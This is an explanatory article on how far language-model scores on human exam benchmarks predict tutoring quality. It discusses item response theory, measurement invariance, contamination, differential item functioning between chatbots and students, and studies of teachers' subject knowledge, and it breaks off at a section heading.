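# Exam Benchmarks as Evidence about AI Tutors and Classroom Assistants

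## What is an exam benchmark, and what does a tutor do that an exam does not ask for?

An exam benchmark is a set of problems written to test human students. Researchers give the problems to an AI model, and its score is the share it answers correctly. The problems may come from a primary-school science test, a college entrance exam or a licensing exam for doctors. Companies publish these scores when they release a new language model, and newspapers rank models by them. Many people also treat the score as a sign of how well a model will teach.

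Few of them spell that step out, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) do in *LiveK12Bench*. They write that before a model can serve as a reliable tutor, "AI must first demonstrate the ability to successfully navigate authentic human examinations." This is hard to dispute as a minimum condition, since a tutor that gets the algebra wrong will sooner or later mislead a student. But a minimum condition does not rank the models that meet it, and whether a model that scores 95 percent will teach better than one that scores 85 depends on what the exam measures and what teaching requires.

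Here, "teaching" covers the work of both AI tutors and classroom assistants. An AI tutor is a system that uses a language model to help a student learn through conversation. A classroom assistant is an AI system that does teachers' work, such as grading, giving feedback, planning lessons or judging them.

### From exam paper to score

Every exam benchmark has a set of questions (called items), an answer key, and a rule for comparing the model's output with the key. The rule is simple when the questions are multiple choice, as in MMLU, which became a standard test of language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. Students collected its 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The model receives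 a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the question. Whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key, and blind guessing scores 25 percent.

The answer to a school mathematics problem is usually a number rather than a multiple-choice letter. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid for a new set of 8,500 word problems, called GSM8K. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve it. No pupil sat these problems as an exam, but researchers use them as they use exam questions. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. These are marked correct because only the final number counts. For essays and long solutions, benchmark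 builders use either human markers or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies.

Benchmark builders also have to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. For the Chinese benchmark *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoided national exam papers, which circulate widely online, and took most of their 13,948 questions from mock exams and small local exams. They keep the test answers private, so developers must submit their model's predictions to get a score.

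Plain accuracy has a weakness that exam boards know well: it mixes the ability of the candidate with the difficulty of the paper. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *K-12EduBench*, deal with this by borrowing item response theory from educational testing. They model the chance that a candidate of ability θ answers an item correctly as

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the item's difficulty, α measures how sharply the item separates strong candidates from weak ones, and γ is the chance of success by guessing. On a four-option item with γ = 0.25, a candidate whose ability exactly equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5 percent of the time. Fitting the formula to many candidates' answers yields an estimate of θ that allows for hard and easy items. Most headline comparisons between models still use plain accuracy.

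The other common measure is the human percentile. The researcher converts the model's answers into an official exam score and looks up what share of human candidates scored lower, so the result depends on who those candidates are. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. A reanalysis by Martinez, which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes, placed it at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among those who qualified as attorneys.

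### How the exams stopped separating the best models

Researchers were giving school exams to machines long before language models could pass them. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, recalls a hand-built system that earned roughly a passing grade on two sections of the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam in 2004, and later proposals to test machines on the SAT and the University of Tokyo entrance exam. Davis thought this approach was misguided because exam writers concentrate on what students find hard and leave out what everybody knows, such as that a watermelon will not fit into a sandwich bag. A passing grade therefore doesn't show that a machine has this everyday knowledge, which we can assume in a student who passes.

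Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, scored less than half marks on fourth-grade science when it started in 2014. Five years later, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of 91.6 percent on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. That score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the exam. Aristo did not attempt the rest, much of which asks for written answers about a diagram.

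Progress was faster after that. The same institute's ARC Challenge Set consists of grade-school science questions that two simple answering programs had got wrong. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) reported that no system tested did significantly better on it than guessing. The table compares early results like these with those OpenAI published for GPT-4.

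| Benchmark | Early result | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge Set | about chance (2018) | 96.3% |
| MMLU | 43.9%, GPT-3 (2020) | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 20.6%, a 6-billion-parameter model (2021) | 92.0% |

The GSM8K row needs a caveat because OpenAI included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data. Even so, the speed of progress surprised people who knew the field. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that reaching 80 percent through fine-tuning alone would require a model with 10^16 parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as the largest model they tested.

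The GPT-4 report also contained the best-known table of student exams. The model scored 700 out of 800 on SAT Math, around the 89th percentile, and earned the top grade of 5 in AP Biology, AP Statistics and several other subjects. It got a 2 in AP English Literature, a score that at least 78 percent of human candidates match or beat. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Llama 3 and Claude 3 reports included similar tables.

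Such unevenness has largely gone. In June 2026 the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) gave eight models that year's gaokao, China's college entrance exam, using versions of the papers that had circulated online (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). Two experienced teachers marked the essays and long solutions blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first place on the physics track with 708 points out of 750, and the newspaper found only small gaps between the leading models' totals. Their essays all earned between 53 and 57 marks out of 60. The differences came mostly from the last and hardest problems in mathematics and physics, where some models skipped steps or used methods from beyond the syllabus. An examiner takes off only a mark or two for that, but a student who has never met the method learns nothing from the solution.

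AI also reached a perfect score in a contest above school level, the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT reported in *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026).

Researchers can still build a school exam on which models score differently. Wang and colleagues collected 200 Chinese high-school exam papers from 2026 and tested twelve models released between late 2024 and February 2026. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 59 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 79 percent, but the best four models were within about four points of one another in both mathematics and chemistry. Accuracy was 26 to 38 points lower when the models had to read the questions from images of whole pages with awkward layouts than when they were given clean text. The size of that gap is uncertain because the clean-text scores are identical to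 the models' scores on the full set of mathematics questions, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same questions.

Repeating questions is another way to bring out differences. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time, and the best score so far is 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). A tutor will get the same easy question from hundreds of students, so this consistency may matter more than another point on the hardest items.

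### One equation and what a tutor does with it

An exam benchmark might include the item 3(x + 4) = 21. Dividing both sides by 3 gives x + 4 = 7, so x = 3. A model that outputs 3 gets the mark and doesn't have to do anything else.

Suppose a student trying to solve 3(x + 4) = 21 writes 3x + 4 = 21, then 3x = 17, then x = 17/3, and shows this to a tutor. The tutor needs to know that the correct answer is 3, but that is the smallest part of the work.

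The first step is to read what the student did. In two of the three lines, the student correctly subtracted 4 from both sides and divided by 3. The mistake is in the first line, where the student multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4. This is an error in distribution, the rule that a number outside a bracket multiplies everything inside it.

Next the tutor must estimate what the student knows, because the same line can have different causes and one wrong answer isn't enough to distinguish them. The student may believe that the 3 multiplies only the x, in which case they need to be taught the rule. Or they may know the rule and have lost the bracket while copying, in which case they need a reminder to check.

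The tutor then chooses how to help. It could ask the student to put 17/3 back into the original equation, where the left side comes to 29 instead of 21. It could ask what the 3 in front of the bracket multiplies, or describe three bags that each hold x marbles and 4 more. These are all scaffolding, which is help that lets students take the next step themselves. Writing out 3x + 12 = 21 would take that step for the student, and announcing x = 3 would leave the student nothing to do. Giving away a solution that the student was meant to find is called answer leakage.

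Last, the tutor has to check whether the help worked. A corrected answer to the same item shows little. A new item is better, but the tutor has to choose it carefully. With 5(x + 2) = 35, a student can divide by 5 and reach x = 5 without distributing. That shortcut doesn't work with 2(x + 5) + 3x = 30. A student who distributes correctly gets 4, and one who repeats the old error gets 5, which is also a whole number and so doesn't signal a mistake. The tutor then uses the student's work on the new item as evidence for the next round of help.

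Software followed this cycle decades before language models. An intelligent tutoring system is a program with hand-built rules, hints and a model of what the student knows. The designers of AutoTutor, an early example, had to write all of its subject knowledge, pedagogy and feedback themselves, according to the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). To estimate what a student knows, many such systems use knowledge tracing, which infers mastery from the student's record of right and wrong answers. The classic version, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, keeps one probability of mastery for each skill.

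Suppose the system puts the chance that our student has mastered distribution at 0.6. It also assumes that a student with the skill slips 10 percent of the time, and that one without it succeeds by luck 20 percent of the time. After the wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

A correct answer on the new item raises the estimate to about 0.46, ignoring the model's allowance for learning between items. The system would therefore set more practice before moving on. The arithmetic is crude, but anyone can inspect it, and it directly affects what the student sees next.

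A developer can now set up an AI tutor with a single prompt, and it can respond to whatever the student types, including half-finished working and complaints. But the evidence about what the student knows is hard to pick out of free-form conversation, and the system does not have to keep an estimate of that knowledge at all. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutors built on language models. In 62 of them, the tutor had an explicit policy for choosing help. Only 20 had an explicit model of the learner, and 14 of those used it to decide what to do next. Tutors built on language models also tend to leak answers, because a model trained to be correct will usually give the full solution.

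Researchers have responded with tutoring benchmarks and simulated students. Tutoring benchmarks score a model's replies to students for teaching quality as well as correctness. Simulated students are language models that play the role of learners, so that developers can train or test a tutor without real students.

### The teacher's other work

A classroom assistant has a longer list of tasks. *OpenLearnLM Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies 11 roles and 46 types of task, based on a four-month consultation with experts. The teaching tasks include designing a curriculum, analyzing a group of learners, producing materials and finding errors in them. Assessment covers diagnosing what a student already knows, giving feedback during a course and grading at the end of it. The list also includes counseling students and parents, budgeting and coordination.

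In one sample item from Lee and colleagues, a chemistry student has written that an exothermic reaction absorbs energy to break bonds, and has picked the option that heat is consumed as products form. The model must identify what the student already knows and what kind of misconception the student has. An ordinary exam item would require only an answer about whether heat is released. Such tests still include exam questions, however. For the part that measures subject knowledge, Lee and colleagues took 798 of their 918 items directly from C-Eval.

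### How one would know that teaching worked

The student with the equation could also type 3(x + 4) = 21 into a chatbot, copy down x = 3 and hand in perfect homework. Assisted performance is how well a student does while the AI is available. Learning gain is the improvement in what the student can do later without it, such as on a paper test the following week. The two can move in opposite directions, since a tutor that gives away every answer raises assisted performance but may produce no learning gain.

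Researchers prefer to measure learning gains with a randomized trial. They randomly assign students to the AI tutor or to another condition, such as ordinary lessons, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and compare their scores afterwards. Because tests have different scales, trials report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the SD on a test is 15 points and the tutored group averages 3 points more, the effect is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

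These measures make it possible to state precisely the claim that good exam scores make good tutors. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a later outcome. An entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher scores later earn better grades. Construct validity is different: it is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A test's predictive validity for students cannot simply be assumed to hold for machines because, as Sühr and colleagues stress, exam makers calibrate their tests on a human population. For an exam benchmark, the relevant outcome is how much students learn when a model tutors them. The most direct test would build the same tutor on several models with different exam scores, randomly assign students to the versions, and see whether learning gains rise with the scores. A trial comparing one tutor with ordinary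 lessons cannot show whether they do, however large the gain, because it includes only one exam score.

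## Does an exam score mean the same for a model as for a student?

A teacher who sees a student score 85 percent on an algebra exam can guess at many skills the exam did not test. The student can probably follow a worked example in the textbook and explain roughly why both sides of an equation get divided by 3. The guess is reasonable because students learn these skills in the same lessons, and people who have one usually have the others.

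Exam boards depend on the same regularity when they try out questions on a sample of the people who will sit the exam and keep the questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. Kearns (2025) explains the statistics behind this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Nobody can observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so researchers infer it from scores that rise and fall together. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a geography quiz. If every test correlates equally with every other, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

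Models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. Kearns cites two earlier analyses in which the average correlation was 0.56 (29 models) and 0.73 (591 models). But models differ in their number of parameters, which has no counterpart in students. In the smaller analysis, the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of that number. In the larger one, size explained a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect size rather than a common skill. Kearns also doubts that any sample of models represents a stable population, since companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. These correlations are also only between benchmarks, so they don't show that a model that answers well also explains well.

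### The argument from measurement

Sühr and colleagues base their case against giving human tests to AI on this difference between people and models. They start from the premise that a test is fitted to a particular population. Its makers write items that should reflect some trait, give them to a sample of the intended candidates, estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait, and revise the items. A small child who took the SAT would also get a score, but nobody would know how to interpret it.

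The next premise is that a score has meaning only through the relation between the items and the trait, which Sühr and colleagues write as

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

Take the item 3(x + 4) = 21. X_i is the candidate's score on it, and ξ is the candidate's ability in algebra, which nobody can see. The loading λ_i is the amount by which the expected score rises with ability. The intercept α_i reflects how easy the item is, and ε_i covers everything else, such as a copying slip or a lucky guess. Suppose that α_i is 0.6 and λ_i is 0.25 for students, with ability measured in standard deviations from the average. An average student then gets the item right 60 percent of the time, and a student one standard deviation above average gets it right 85 percent of the time, so a correct answer is some evidence of ability. If λ_i were zero, it would be no evidence at all. (The straight line is a simplification.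 The curve of item response theory does the same job without ever predicting more than 100 percent.)

To compare two groups on a test, these relations must be the same in both. This property is measurement invariance, and its formal definition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

The left side is the distribution of scores among members of group g whose ability is y. The right side is the distribution among all candidates with that ability. Once we know how good a candidate is at algebra, also knowing the candidate's group should not help us predict the score. Suppose an examiner turns an algebra equation into a long word problem about a grocer's discounts. Of two students equally good at algebra, the one still learning the language of the exam will get it wrong more often. The item is not invariant between native speakers and learners, and it makes the learners look worse at algebra than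 they are.

The last premise is that language models do not belong to the population used to calibrate these exams. The loadings and intercepts may differ for models, or the human trait may not exist in them in the same form. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They conclude that a model's score on a human exam does not measure the human ability until somebody has shown that the test works the same way for models. The model may still be able to do algebra, but its score does not prove that it has the same ability as a student with that score.

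Their own demonstration uses a personality questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explains 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6 percent in GPT-4's. This is evidence against using that questionnaire on GPT-4, but only weak evidence about exams. Personality items have no right answer, whereas a model that solves an algebra item however it is worded can clearly do some algebra. The differences between a hundred runs of one model are also random variation rather than differences between individuals. To apply to exams, the premise about invariance needs evidence from exam items.

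### Similar totals on different questions

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with students on individual exam items. Differential item functioning means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Exam boards look for it to find questions that are unfair to, say, second-language speakers. To check one item on a 22-item test, for example, researchers can compare the chatbots and students who got 15 of the other 21 items right. If 90 percent of those chatbots but only half of those students solved the remaining item, it works differently for the two groups.

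Zeinfeld and colleagues made this comparison at all levels of ability at once, with a logistic regression for each item:

logit P(correct) = β0 + β1·R + β2·G + β3·(R × G)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. R is the candidate's score on all the other items, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β2 differs from zero, one group has an advantage over equally able members of the other. If β3 differs from zero, the size of that advantage changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item when the difference was statistically significant and the group terms improved the fit by a set margin.

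The human answers came from 931 high-school students who took a 22-item chemistry diagnostic and more than 4,800 people who answered 40 quantitative items from a university entrance exam. The six chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, working from a PDF and returning only a list of final answers.

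The regression flagged ten of the 40 entrance-exam items, six in the chatbots' favor and four in the students'. It also flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items, four in the chatbots' favor and six in the students'. Yet the two groups' overall chemistry results were close, with students averaging 71 percent correct across the items and chatbots 76 percent. The table gives raw success rates for the flagged chemistry items that two subject experts discussed.

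| Item | Students | Chatbots | What the item requires, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Keeping track of amount, volume and concentration over several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment, not just the metal |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states and following the electrons |
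| 6 | 92% | 48% | Reading incomplete particle diagrams or matching labels to pictures (with item 7) |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | As for item 6 |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | A chain of calculations from gas volume to mass |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gases |

In the experts' view, the chatbots did well where a formal rule settles the matter, and the students did well with pictures, hints in the wording and long calculations. Item 12 matters most for teaching. Its wrong options cater to a belief that many students hold, that salt is made of atoms. A student who avoids the trap has probably got past that belief. A chatbot that avoids it may never have been prone to it, so the same correct answer is evidence of different things. (Whether a model can estimate which items students will find hard is a separate question.)

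Zeinfeld and colleagues checked how often the method raises false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students and rerunning the analysis 50 times on each test. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but in chemistry it repeatedly flagged three items that were only weakly related to the rest of the test. One of these, item 5, is among the ten, so nine is a safer count. An older technique, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, was much noisier. It marked item 6 as favoring the chatbots, although they did 44 points worse on it than the students.

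The experts' account is less secure than the statistics, because the experts knew in advance which group each item favored and did not compare the flagged items with the others. The chatbot sample is also odd, because twenty runs of one model are much more alike than twenty students, and pooling older and newer models produces two peaks in the score distribution. Zeinfeld and colleagues add that some of the questions may have been in the newer models' training data. The method also has to match chatbots with equally able students, which will get harder as models improve because few students get nearly everything right.

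A year earlier, *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025), by the same group, examined whole answer sheets to find a way to catch students who copy from a chatbot. Item response theory predicts that a candidate with 15 correct answers will mostly have solved the 15 easiest items. One of the paper's statistics counts exceptions, which are pairs of items where the candidate failed the easier one and solved the harder one. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all deviated from the expected pattern significantly more than students did, both on the same chemistry test and on a 20-item quantitative section. They also differed from one another. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones will fail on other items. Still, the result shows that a total score is less informative for a chatbot than for a student.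 If a student scores 15 out of 22, a teacher can guess fairly well which 15 items the student solved, but the teacher can't do that for a chatbot with the same score.

Translating an exam question can change how hard it is for models relative to other questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested translated versions of MMLU and of MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On average, 48 percent of the MGSM items and 32 percent of the MMLU items worked differently from their English originals, and for MMLU in Swahili the figure was 69 percent. A ranking of models based on English questions may therefore be unreliable for a school that teaches in Swahili.

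### What benchmark builders check

Few benchmark builders test for any of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 38 percent took items from human exams or other existing sources. About 53 percent came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten set a complete real-world task. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

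Bean and colleagues use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) to show how an exam made for people can mislead when a model takes it. Candidates take the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large, awkward numbers, which language models have trouble with. Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K point by point. They found it a generally valid test of grade-school word problems but doubted broader claims that it measures logical reasoning. A GSM8K score is even weaker evidence that a model can teach mathematics.

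### Leaked questions and telltale options

Contamination raises a score without raising the ability behind it. In the formula above, a leaked item has a higher intercept α_i for the models that saw it, while ξ is unchanged. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) therefore treats contamination as a kind of differential item functioning. It compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, since a model that has memorized the wording should do better on the original. Xiao and Cheng first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions raised accuracy on the original wording by about 19 points relative to the paraphrases. Training on the legitimate practice questions had no such effect.

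They then ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original and the paraphrased questions. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. Contamination had apparently helped most of these models about equally. This is reassuring for ranking models, although the sample consists of older open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. It doesn't support comparing models with students, because students have not memorized the exam questions.

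*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost an average of 7 points on MMLU when the questions were reworded, and nearly 20 points in law. The study attributes much of this to familiarity with the original wording, but part of such a drop can occur because the new wording is harder. On one of Xiao and Cheng's four benchmarks, models with no known contamination lost about 21 points because the paraphrases were harder than the original questions.

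A cleaner test uses an exam written after the model was trained. South Korea's college entrance exam suits this purpose because its writers go into isolation about 40 days beforehand, without phones or computers, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025). *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models' results on Vietnam's 2025 national exams, which had been public for over a year, with their results on the exams released on June 19, 2026. Models that had memorized the 2025 papers should have scored lower on the new ones, after adjusting for any change in difficulty for human candidates. Across ten subjects, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A modest effect could easily go undetected with so few subjects, but old exam papers evidently don't always inflate scores by much.

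A candidate can also sometimes pick the right option on a multiple-choice question without solving the problem. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on surface features of the questions, mainly counts of words and word pairs. The classifiers predicted the correct answer well above chance on several of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. None of the 19 was a school exam, and the evidence that language models exploit such cues was inconclusive.

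*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested models on university-entrance questions after replacing the correct option in each with "None of the other answers." If the options for 3(x + 4) = 21 were 2, 3, 5 and 7, that phrase would replace the 3. A candidate who solves the equation can still answer correctly, but one who looks for the likeliest option will be drawn to a wrong one. The 950 questions were in Spanish and had never been public, so leaked papers are unlikely to explain the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 68 percent to 10, far below what guessing would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 89 to 62 and GPT-4o from 84 to 69, which reversed their order. The reasoning model o3-mini, released in early 2025, lost the smallest share of its score, going from 93 to 79. Students would probably find the altered questions harder too, so not all of the loss reflects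 reliance on cues. Still, a change of format can reverse the order of two models, so a five-point lead on the original exam is weak grounds for choosing between them.

### The score as a work sample

A user can still reasonably treat an exam score as a work sample. Employers sometimes ask an applicant to do a piece of the job, such as translating a page, and judge the result without any theory of the applicant's mind. In the same way, a user can infer from a model's score of 95 percent that it will probably get about 95 percent of similar questions right. This prediction doesn't assume that the model has an ability like a student's, so it doesn't require measurement invariance between the two. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly treats invariance as a formal requirement when researchers compare groups on an underlying construct.

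Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models. They cite evidence from image recognition that models often keep their rank on a recreated test even when their accuracy changes. They add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which we can't safely assume of competing commercial models.

The reply preserves much of the value of exam scores as evidence. A school that wants software to check answers to algebra homework needs software that gets algebra right, and an exam score bears directly on that. Whether scores also predict how well a model tutors is then a question of predictive validity, which experiments can settle even if nobody can say what the scores measure.

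But treating an exam as a work sample does not justify using the human percentile to describe a model's ability. "Better than 90 percent of candidates" is true of a total on one paper, but most people hear it as a statement about ability, and comparing ability requires invariance. The user also can't infer from a good score, as a teacher might with a student, that the model has skills the paper did not test. A work sample is evidence about similar work, and a tutor's work is mostly unlike an exam. Students send half-finished working and photographs of notebooks, and even a change from clean text to page images lowered models' scores on the Chinese papers that Wang and colleagues used. Leaked questions and answer options that give away the answer can also help a model on an exam, but it will have neither when the next student asks a question. A chemistry class also needs the chemistry score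 rather than an overall average, which depends on the mix of subjects. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model can gain more on the average from being good at law than from being good at chemistry.

Exam scores and tutoring scores could rise together across a mixed group of models simply because larger models tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. This correlation would still help someone choosing between a very small model and a very large one, but a school deciding between two leading models a few points apart would need to know whether it holds among models of similar size.

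## How much does a tutor's own mastery of the subject matter?

The best argument for exam benchmarks is that they count wrong answers. A student who asks about 3(x + 4) = 21 usually cannot check the reply, because one who could would have little need to ask. If the tutor has wrongly worked out x = 17/3, all its hints will lead toward that answer, however patient and well phrased they are. Correctness is therefore a minimum requirement, and exams are a cheap way to measure it. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) go further in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. After trying ChatGPT's worked solutions as hints, they predicted that AI would be able to produce an effective tutor by itself in subjects where it scores highly on tests.

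Education researchers have long asked the same thing about people: does a teacher who knows more mathematics teach it better?

### What teachers know and what their students learn

In March 1875, applicants to teach in California's elementary schools took a day-long exam worth 1,000 points. One arithmetic item asked them to divide 88 into two parts in the ratio of 2/3 to 4/5. Only 50 points were for the theory and practice of teaching, with questions such as how to interest "lazy and careless pupils." In *Those Who Understand*, the education researcher Shulman (1986) found the same balance in exams from other states. A century later, states were judging teachers on planning and classroom management but not on knowledge of their subject. Shulman thought both approaches were mistaken: "Mere content knowledge is likely to be as useless pedagogically as content-free skill."

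Shulman distinguished content knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject itself and why its claims are true, from pedagogical content knowledge, which is knowledge of how to make the subject understandable. The second kind includes knowing which explanations and examples work, what makes a topic hard, and which misconceptions students bring to it and how to change them. A teacher with content knowledge can solve 3(x + 4) = 21 and justify each step. With pedagogical content knowledge, the teacher also expects that a student may multiply only the x by 3, and has an example ready, such as three bags that each hold x + 4 marbles. Shulman argued that a proper exam for teachers could distinguish a biology teacher from a biology major by asking which misunderstandings of photosynthesis preadolescents are most likely to have.

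The closest human counterpart to an exam benchmark is a mathematics test that researchers in rural Brazil gave to fourth graders and their teachers. The teachers' scores predicted how much the students gained. A study in Belize had a similar result using teachers' scores on the exam that children there take at the end of primary school. In *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement*, Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005) discuss both studies but warn that the results may not apply to the United States, where teachers' knowledge may be higher and more uniform. The same warning applies to leading AI models, whose exam scores are high and close together.

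Hill and colleagues' study covered 1,190 first graders and 1,773 third graders in 115 American elementary schools. Their teachers answered up to 30 multiple-choice items. Fourteen tested common knowledge, such as the value of x in 10^x = 1. The other sixteen tested mathematics that few people outside teaching need. For one item, teachers saw three ways of multiplying 35 by 25 and had to decide which would work for any two whole numbers.

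The researchers then measured how much each student gained on a standardized test over a year, allowing for family background, absences, the teacher's experience and other factors. Students gained about two and a quarter points more for each standard deviation increase in their teacher's knowledge, equivalent to half to two-thirds of a month's extra progress. No other teacher characteristic in the analysis predicted as much. Teachers' knowledge of language arts did not significantly predict gains in mathematics, so the result doesn't simply reflect general ability.

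The relationship leveled off, though. Students of the least knowledgeable fifth of first-grade teachers gained nearly 10 points less than students of the top tenth, when the average gain was 58. Above that bottom fifth, further knowledge made little systematic difference. In third grade, students of the weakest 30 percent of teachers gained less than students of the strongest 40 percent, and the leveling-off was less distinct. Hill and colleagues suggest that the harder mathematics challenged more of the teachers. This is roughly what we would expect if teachers need a minimum level of knowledge that rises with the difficulty of the material. But the test combined common and specialized knowledge, so we cannot tell which helped the students.

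Baumert, Kunter and colleagues (2010), in *Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress*, measured content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge separately in 181 German mathematics teachers and followed 4,353 of their students through tenth grade. For one item on the content test, teachers had to say whether 0.999… equals 1 and give detailed reasons. On the pedagogical test, they had to give as many ways as possible of explaining to a puzzled student why (−1) × (−1) = 1, and sketch a parallelogram to which students might fail to apply the area formula.

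The table gives standardized coefficients, so 0.42 means the outcome rises by 0.42 standard deviations when the teacher's knowledge rises by one standard deviation. The first row is adjusted for students' earlier achievement and background and for whether the class was in the academic track.

| Outcome | Pedagogical content knowledge | Content knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Class achievement in mathematics | 0.42 | 0.30 |
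| Cognitive challenge of the tasks set | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Match between tasks and curriculum | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Individual support, as students rated it | 0.26 | −0.06 |

Pedagogical content knowledge had a large effect. If the teachers of two similar classes differed by two standard deviations in this knowledge, their classes would finish the year between 0.33 and 0.46 SD apart. By comparison, the average student progressed by only 0.35 SD that year. Teachers with more content knowledge set tasks that fitted the curriculum better, but their tasks were no more challenging and they gave students no more individual support.

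These are correlations, since nobody assigned teachers to classes at random, and scores on the two tests were correlated at 0.79. All the teachers had also studied mathematics at university, so the study cannot show what happens when a teacher doesn't know the subject. For that, Baumert and colleagues rely on case studies, in which teachers with a weak grasp of the mathematics could not explain it well, whatever their teaching skills. Conversely, one teacher, known in the literature as Ms. Daniels, understood the division of fractions reasonably well but could not give her students a correct representation of it.

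Teachers trained for the academic track were 1.26 SD ahead of teachers trained for the other tracks in content knowledge, but only 0.43 SD ahead in pedagogical content knowledge, which is knowledge of how to teach the subject. The leads differed this much even though people acquire both kinds of knowledge in the same training and the same classrooms. Language models learn differently, so researchers have to test on models whether those that solve more problems tutor better.

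### How often AI tutors are wrong

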